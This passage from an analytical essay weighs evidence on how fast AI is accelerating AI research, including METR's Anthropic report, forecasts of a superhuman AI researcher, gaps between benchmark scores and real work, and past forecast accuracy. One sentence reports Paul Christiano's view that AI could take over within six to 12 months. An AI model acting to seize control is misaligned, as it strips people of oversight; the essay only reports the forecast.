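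The remaining evidence is mostly the AECI. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates from it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Rodriguez says that nearly all of them were around two, which makes the extremes less worrying than they look.

Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord estimates from the scores that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also considers whether unusually high training compute or tuning to Anthropic's internal tests made the Mythos jump temporary. METR saw the training compute figures and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause, which counts against Ord's explanation, but outsiders cannot check those figures.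 The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic did not let it publish.

The choice of baseline also matters, because Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If they improved at a quarter below the normal rate, correcting for this reduces an apparent acceleration of 1.9 times to 1.4. METR also gets 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

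The AECI's tasks are easy to check, and AI tends to improve fastest on such tasks because developers can train on them automatically. If AI's progress on messier work has not sped up as much, the index overstates the acceleration that matters for transforming society. It can also understate acceleration. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

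METR studied only Anthropic, and the pace of progress among the best public models has not doubled. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch AI's index was close to the existing trend, and the time horizon METR measures was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November. If the whole industry had sped up twofold since October 2025, we would expect a doubling time nearer two months. Unreleased models could explain part of the gap. An acceleration of between 1.4 and 2 times at Anthropic, and less across the industry, seems a reasonable estimate without access to the redacted evidence.

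### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has a formal reason to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets Anthropic make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development.

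In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, though still substantial. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

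Anthropic's later statements moved towards METR's view. In September, it estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 in its technical document for Claude Opus 5.5. In a share prospectus of 2 November, it said it "may imminently meet" its definition (quoted in Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Three days later, the co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He defended the redactions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed its threshold, judging by both the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

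METR's central figures don't quite support that last claim. If overall progress is about twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has less than doubled the rate. The difference may mean little, because Anthropic has more data than anyone else and its statement partly concerns future models. Anthropic is about to sell shares and benefits from an impression of rapid progress, but crossing the threshold also creates expensive obligations for it.

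### How AI Futures got from 1.7 to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts that relied on it more than on any other evidence. They estimated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Two simple calculations give about the same figure. Raising METR's estimate of overall acceleration to the power of 0.8 gives 2^0.8 = 1.74, and taking 80% of the increase in the benchmark result gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. For METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3, the first method gives 1.2 to 2.4.

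A 1.7-fold acceleration is much more significant than a 1.7-fold labour uplift. In the earlier example, where experiments take up half the schedule, AI must make people nearly six times as productive for a project to finish 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold AI-driven acceleration in November 2026 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They then estimated when a company would have a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which could replace its human researchers.

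| Method | Main assumption | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Claude's share of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | each point on the capability index adds a growing amount of uplift | July or December 2027 |
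| Davidson's simple model | a software-only singularity occurs | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI-driven acceleration is 1.7 in November 2026 | median February 2027 |

The research-taste estimate is the most informative of the simple methods because it does not require any further acceleration. It gives July or September, depending on whether one allows for uncertainty in the model's parameters. It still depends on assumptions about how good an AI's taste is now and how good a SAR's must be, and nobody has directly measured either.

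The estimate from automation levels depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose Claude led 1% of Anthropic's research in January 2026 and 25% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in May or June 2028, while an S-shaped curve reaches 92% in March 2027. The late-2027 estimate lies between those dates. Even complete automation of today's tasks would fall short of a SAR if people still had to supervise the work or if new tasks appeared as AI took over the old ones.

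Two of the methods use employees' own reports of how much AI helps them. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that these reports may be too optimistic, though they think an exponential curve may be too cautious. The estimate from uplift per ECI point gives December 2027 if the reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation until the past year. The researcher Tom Davidson's simple model assumes a software-only singularity, the likelihood of which is disputed. The methods' broad agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them extrapolate from the same year of data from one company.

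The AI Futures Model gives the earliest date, a median of February 2027 for the SAR. It simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about how well AI does research and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Lifland and colleagues got this median by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. It is earlier than the research-taste estimate partly because, in the typical remaining simulation, AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model also lets automation speed up progress further. When they also required an AI-driven acceleration of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

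Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. The filtered forecast therefore comes from unusual simulations. If the filter keeps only those close to 1.7, it also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. For example, suppose that 80% of simulations have an acceleration of 1.2, 17% have 1.4 and 3% have 1.7, and that the chance of METR finding what it did is 10% at 1.2, 30% at 1.4 and 60% at 1.7. Bayes' rule then gives the three groups 54%, 34% and 12% of the probability, whereas a strict filter would give all of it to the 1.7 group.

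A result to which the model gave such a low probability is also evidence that the model was wrong, so we shouldn't necessarily trust its earlier percentages. Perhaps it underestimated how useful AI that falls somewhat short of full automation would be. Lifland and colleagues tried several explanations but could not reach a firm conclusion. Their own forecast is more cautious than the filtered model's median. They all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

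### Other forecasters after METR's report

Some people who had expected a slower loop changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong, and that METR's findings made him think superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) is much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies will build it within the next year at about one in three.

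If Ord's reading of the scores is right, Greenblatt's original expectation was nearly correct. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt's revision therefore depends on accepting METR's wider judgement, including the evidence that only METR saw.

Mowshowitz summarises two other prominent responses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that progress is on course to become very rapid very soon, and that AI could take over within six to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until they have better alignment and security methods. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. These forecasts are for different events, and Christiano's warning that a takeover could happen within a year is not a median estimate.

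Mowshowitz changed his view only slightly, because he had already believed what the companies said about their internal pace. He puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default outcome. Other forecasters should hardly change their views if they had already allowed for a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but should revise them a good deal if they had assumed none.

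These responses add little independent evidence, since nearly everyone who revised their forecast did so because of the same report. If METR is wrong about the redacted evidence, those revisions are probably all wrong in the same direction.

### Whether the acceleration will keep growing

A forecaster could accept METR's estimate and still doubt a very early date. Progress could be twice as fast and stay that way, as it would if the supply of chips grew steadily and r were 0.5. The same twofold speedup could also be an early stage of a feedback loop with r at 2. One measurement of the current pace cannot distinguish between these two cases.

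The difference matters more the further away a milestone is. The table gives the wait for milestones that would have taken two, five, ten or 24 years at the old pace.

| Pace of progress from now on | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the old pace | 1.4 years | 3.6 years | 7.1 years | 17 years |
| 2 times the old pace | 1.0 year | 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 12 years |
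| 2 times now, doubling every year | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |

If the pace keeps rising instead of staying at twice the old rate, a forecaster who already thinks the milestone is two years away would expect it only about three months sooner. Someone who thinks it is 24 years away, roughly the distance to the expert panel's 2050, would expect it nearly nine years sooner. The calculation favours an early date because it applies Anthropic's acceleration to the whole field and assumes that the panellists had allowed for none. But it shows how someone could accept a consensus view of how much progress remains and still expect AGI around 2030.

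METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. Some evidence suggests compute is scarce. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. But Anthropic may have needed much of that compute to serve customers, so the spending is only weak evidence that researchers are short of it.

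People also remain central to the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish's summary of the report is that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. A defender of short timelines can reply that the loop could still strengthen a lot, since Anthropic has got this far with AI mostly assisting, while a sceptic can point out that the remaining tasks are the hardest for AI.

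Experiments could also keep the pace of progress from doubling every year. In the bottom row of the table, progress is about 19 times as fast as the old rate by the time it covers 24 years' worth. If the acceleration came only from faster work, people's work would have to make up at least about 95% of the original schedule, even if that work came to take almost no time. A company whose researchers spend a fifth of the schedule waiting for chips could not exceed a speed-up of five unless it also got many more chips, learned much more from each experiment, or found a way to do without most experiments.

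## Whether test scores carry over to real work

METR's time horizons and the capability indexes are based mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. Forecasters with short timelines treat rising scores on these tasks as progress towards automating work in general. Forecasters with longer timelines think that test designers have picked tasks that are easy to state and check, and have left out what makes most jobs hard. Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

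Almost everyone accepts that models do better in tests than at work. METR warned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance. The disagreement is about how the gap changes over time. If the tasks AI can do at work are always 1/32 as long as those it can do in tests, work lags tests by five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. If the horizon at work doubles only half as often as the horizon in tests, the gap doubles every eight months at that pace, and a forecaster can't correct for it with a fixed delay.

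### What the test tasks leave out

To gauge how far its tasks are from ordinary work, METR scored them on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a single mistake is costly and whether the environment changes during the task. Second Thoughts reports that tasks in the original suite scored 3.2 out of 16 on average and never more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A forecaster who applies the trend to AI research therefore extends it to messier work as well as to later years.

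Witkin argues that METR should have used performance on the messier half of its tasks as its main result, since those tasks are closer to real work. No model in METR's 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of them. The best reply is that METR's findings were fairly consistent across levels of messiness, which suggests that performance on messy work lags by a roughly constant amount. But that comparison stops at a messiness score of 8, and the gap may well be larger beyond it. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is much harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. Models also did poorly on the judgement tasks in METR's November update.

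Witkin also objects that models may have seen the answers. METR took 97 of its original 170 tasks from HCAST, a collection in which about 34% of tasks have public solutions. Memorised answers would inflate the horizons, but they would make the trend steeper only if newer models had memorised more of them, which is possible. However, METR added new tasks in November that models are less likely to have seen, and the horizon has kept doubling at about the same pace since then.

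His sharpest criticism is of how METR measured the time people take on the tasks. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful timings per task. It also paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so slow workers earned more. But bonuses for success and speed gave testers a reason to finish quickly. On a task that takes four hours on average, a tester on $75 an hour would get $150 for succeeding and another $300 for being the fastest. Taking an extra hour would earn $75 but put the $300 at risk, and a one-in-three chance of $300 is worth $100. The small sample is harder to defend, since three people from METR's circle can't represent all programmers, though a uniform bias would leave the trend unchanged.

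### When half the time is enough

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts METR's graph for the sake of argument but disputes the conclusions people draw from it. The headline horizon requires success only half the time, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of generative AI. When some commentators worried that Mythos Preview had become too capable for METR's tests to measure, Marcus replied that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success. He adds that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years, so tasks of a day or two cover only part of the job.

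A 50% success rate can still save a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes one. If the attempt fails, the person does the task from scratch. The average cost is one hour of checking plus half of eight hours, so five hours instead of eight. In general, it is worth letting the AI try if

checking time / working time < success rate

If an AI succeeds on 50% of attempts, using it saves time only when checking its work takes less than half as long as doing the work. This assumes the check catches every failure and a failed attempt does no damage. A programmer can often test a small program in minutes, but someone looking for a subtle mistake in a research plan may have to redo most of the thinking. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest for judgement-heavy work, which the tests mostly leave out.

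Marcus acknowledges that the 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% curve but is much lower. Defenders of short timelines can reply that a stricter standard delays the predicted dates but doesn't stop the trend. That reply applies to real work only if the 80% horizon grows about as fast there as it does in tests.

### Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google

AI companies can measure how often AI succeeds at the tasks their own staff give it. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly results for January to July, and it extended the series in November. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses these data to argue that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do.

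Naam puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He uses models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate their horizons on METR's tests. These estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long as the horizons on real tasks. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the horizon on real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

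Some of this gap is unsurprising because, as Naam notes, an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three, or seven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam recognises that exponential growth would soon close even the full gap, so his argument depends on the growth rate. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or the METR trend would predict.

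### A check against OpenAI's own numbers

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for tasks of two lengths. Fitting METR's type of curve to those rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a rough estimate of the time horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
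| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The October estimate matches Naam's 16 minutes, although his includes an upward adjustment and this one doesn't. If one request in ten were impossible, excluding those requests would raise the October estimate to about 26 minutes, still a small fraction of nine hours. Naam is probably right about the size of the gap at OpenAI. His nine-minute figure for Google is less certain because it comes from one writer's reading of one chart.

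His claim about growth is harder to judge. The 80% horizon in the table barely grows, as he says, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's tests. The 80% estimates are much less certain because they lie far below the shortest tasks used to fit the curve. Rounding in the published percentages could put the March figure anywhere from nine to 17 minutes and the October figure from 12 to 21, so the 80% horizon may not have grown at all or may have more than doubled. Naam's more detailed monthly data should give a better estimate, but they cover only a few months.

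The choice of success threshold changes the forecast by more than a decade. Starting from October 2026, a 50% horizon that doubles every five months would reach a work-month in about May 2029, while an 80% horizon that grows 1.3-fold every seven months would take until early 2041. Seven months of data can't support either date, but the 50% estimate is better measured.

OpenAI's figures also mix changes in AI with changes in what people ask it to do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks. Success rates can rise without any progress in AI if researchers learn which requests suit an agent, and they can hide progress if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. For example, if agents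 succeed at 60% of clear requests and 20% of vague ones, and 60% of requests are clear, the overall success rate is 44%. If both rates then rise by ten points while the share of clear requests falls to 40%, the overall rate rises by only two points, to 46%.

The method probably also makes the agents look more capable than they are. In the September edition, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which are likely to be the hardest for agents. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months also involved at least one human intervention.

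The agents were not consistently better at work that is easier to check. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The agents did worse at much of the coding, even though a computer can check code more easily than a written explanation. The coding tasks may have been longer. But a large company's software also has many dependencies and unwritten conventions that a self-contained programming test lacks, so even strong coding scores may not carry over fully to coding at work.

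### Developers, releases and research papers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from self-reports.

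Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would not otherwise be worth their time. A researcher might build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, without adding much to the project.

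Even the lower figures may be too high. A threefold speed-up means tasks take 67% less time. If respondents overstated the saving by 40 percentage points, as developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true saving would be 27% and the speed-up only about 1.4 times. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public results of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

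OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and reports a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7, which is within the range from METR's survey. This estimate is still based on opinion, though people may think harder about losing four colleagues in ten than about an abstract multiplier.

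Measures of output avoid this problem. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases could arise even if the code was good. If coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else, releases rise by 30%. Design, testing and decisions about what to build then limit the rate of releases. Downloads may have lagged because the extra software was less useful, or because people already had most of the programs they wanted.

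In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the step from engineering to research more directly. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result. These findings fit the claim that tests miss the hard part, and they fit it better than any productivity figure does. But the study covered only two papers, the judges had already answered the questions in their own way, and developers have since released stronger models.

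### Revenue and adoption

The leading AI developers' fast-growing revenue is some evidence that AI does useful work, since customers would be unlikely to spend about $100 billion a year on something that worked only in tests. But that is about 0.1% of world output, and it combines spending on agents that do a job alone with spending on assistants that help someone do it. Some of the money also pays for experiments that customers may abandon.

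Business use has grown much more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same US Census question. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

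A firm may hold back from using agents because they make too many mistakes, or because it has yet to reorganise its work, secure its data and settle who is liable when something goes wrong. Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that distrust slows adoption, but that distrust could be sensible caution about unreliable agents or a cause of delay even though the agents are reliable. Profits are no easier to interpret, since agents may be saving companies very little, or competition may be forcing companies to pass the savings on to customers.

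The employment figures are also ambiguous. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may now do the work that firms used to give to beginners. Firms may also have cut junior hiring in those jobs for other reasons, or because they expected AI that doesn't exist yet. The absence of wider job losses could equally mean that AI can't do most jobs or that employers have been slow to try it.

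OpenAI is a good place to separate weak capability from slow uptake, because its staff know the tools well and have early access to the best models. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. In a poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Yet agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so slow uptake can't explain most of the gap at OpenAI. Other companies have less expertise and more obstacles, so they probably face both weak capability and slow uptake.

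### Whether automating AI research is enough

Forecasters with short timelines can accept nearly all of this and still expect transformative AI soon. They argue that AI only has to automate AI research first, and doesn't need to be good at ordinary jobs yet. Much of that research consists of code and experiments with measurable results, so it resembles METR's tests more than most work does. Once AI can do this research, they argue, the systems it builds will learn to do the messier jobs.

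METR's report on Anthropic supports part of this reply, because it attributes most of the acceleration there to AI that was mainly assisting people. An agent that fails half the time can speed up research if researchers can quickly discard its failures. So low success rates on long tasks are compatible with substantial acceleration, and Naam's figures don't refute METR's.

The evidence for full automation is weaker, because OpenAI's disappointing success rates are for AI research itself. People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, pre-training researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead for long. The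 post-training and safety researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named.

There is little sign so far that the surge in agent use has made OpenAI's models improve much faster. TechRadar reports that the company's internal capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, so the small difference may mean nothing. Most of the extra use came after May, and research done then may not have reached a finished model by October. A similar rate a year from now would be much stronger evidence against rapid acceleration.

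The feedback loop may also be too weak to sustain itself. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger, even if AI did all the research. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be the next to do so. His estimate depends on how quickly research gets harder, which is no easier for him to measure than for the forecasters he criticises.

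Repeated tests on real requests would show most directly whether the gap is closing. OpenAI could keep several hundred of the requests its researchers made in October 2026 and give them to each new model, which would remove the effect of changes in what people delegate. If the 80% horizon on those requests grew about eightfold in a year, it would match a four-month doubling time in tests, and a forecaster could allow for the gap with a fixed delay. If the horizon only doubled, the gap would become four times as wide, and dates taken from METR's trend would be much too early for work that needs reliable results.

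Other signs would be easier for outsiders to see. Fewer of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks would need human intervention, software releases would start to catch up with the amount of code, and researchers would accept AI answers to questions like those Kirgis and colleagues set. Outsiders could also check scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that AI can complete. Marcus guessed in May that Mythos Preview would manage less than 20%. A score several times as high would be evidence against his view even if the AI still sometimes failed, because these jobs are much closer to ordinary work than METR's tasks.

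## Whether forecasters have been too slow or too fast

People who expect transformative AI soon often argue that the consensus has underestimated the speed of AI progress before, so its current dates are probably too late. We can check the claim about past forecasts, because forecasters have made many dated predictions about AI since 2022 and some have come due. Most of the predictions concern test scores and revenue. Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI itself, so the claim that current dates are too late depends on inferring that forecasters make similar errors about transformative AI.

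### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, gives an early test. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the tournament's 80 superforecasters and 89 experts stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result AI achieved.

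| Test | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every test. But the same tournament's forecasts for climate technology were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.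 So the participants did not generally underestimate technological progress. Experts in both fields were more optimistic than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly.

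### Eighteen months of scores

In October 2026 Todd scored a more recent set of forecasts, including his own. Many come from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on one round of that panel's questions, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The table shows the forecasts Todd discusses, plus that round's question about mathematics.

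| Question | Who | Date made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd (most of the panel expected less) | from August 2025 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd (experts, superforecasters and public averaged well below him) | from August 2025 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
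| 80% time horizon | most forecasters | from August 2025 | 3 hours by end of 2026 | passed in April 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | Todd | from August 2025 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | on track |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | superforecasters | from August 2025 | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters | from August 2025 | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
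| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | April 2025 | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers | December 2024 | median about 2054 | computer-checked proof in November 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | panel experts | August to September 2025 | 60% by 2040 | same proof |

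Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

Critics accused him of believing company hype when he argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so his own record is a useful check. Of the rough projections he published then for the end of 2026, about three were on track and three or four were too slow. Three of his five formal forecasts for the panel fell within his stated ranges, while the other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too slow. He may have been too optimistic only on revenue, where his median forecast for the leading developers was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

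Todd gives two main reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, although a model that goes from 2% to 4% has improved about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then became more accurate. Moving all of his dates earlier now because his past forecasts were too slow would correct the same mistakes twice.

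The FrontierMath miss is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI corrected many of the test's problems in June 2026, and a faulty answer key can lower even a perfect model's score. But the 40% score at the end of 2025 came before the correction and was already higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The largest miss, measured in years, was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations, but formal validation could take several years.

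The evidence for a second solution is much stronger. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote that he had worked with Claude, which "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement, not an easier one, and several separately written programs had checked the reasoning. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz reports in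 *AI #196* (2026).

The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證* (2026). That is little reason to doubt the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers paying the prize. Whether AI "solved" the problem is more debatable, since a mathematician worked with it throughout, but Claude's part easily meets the panel's looser standard of substantial help.

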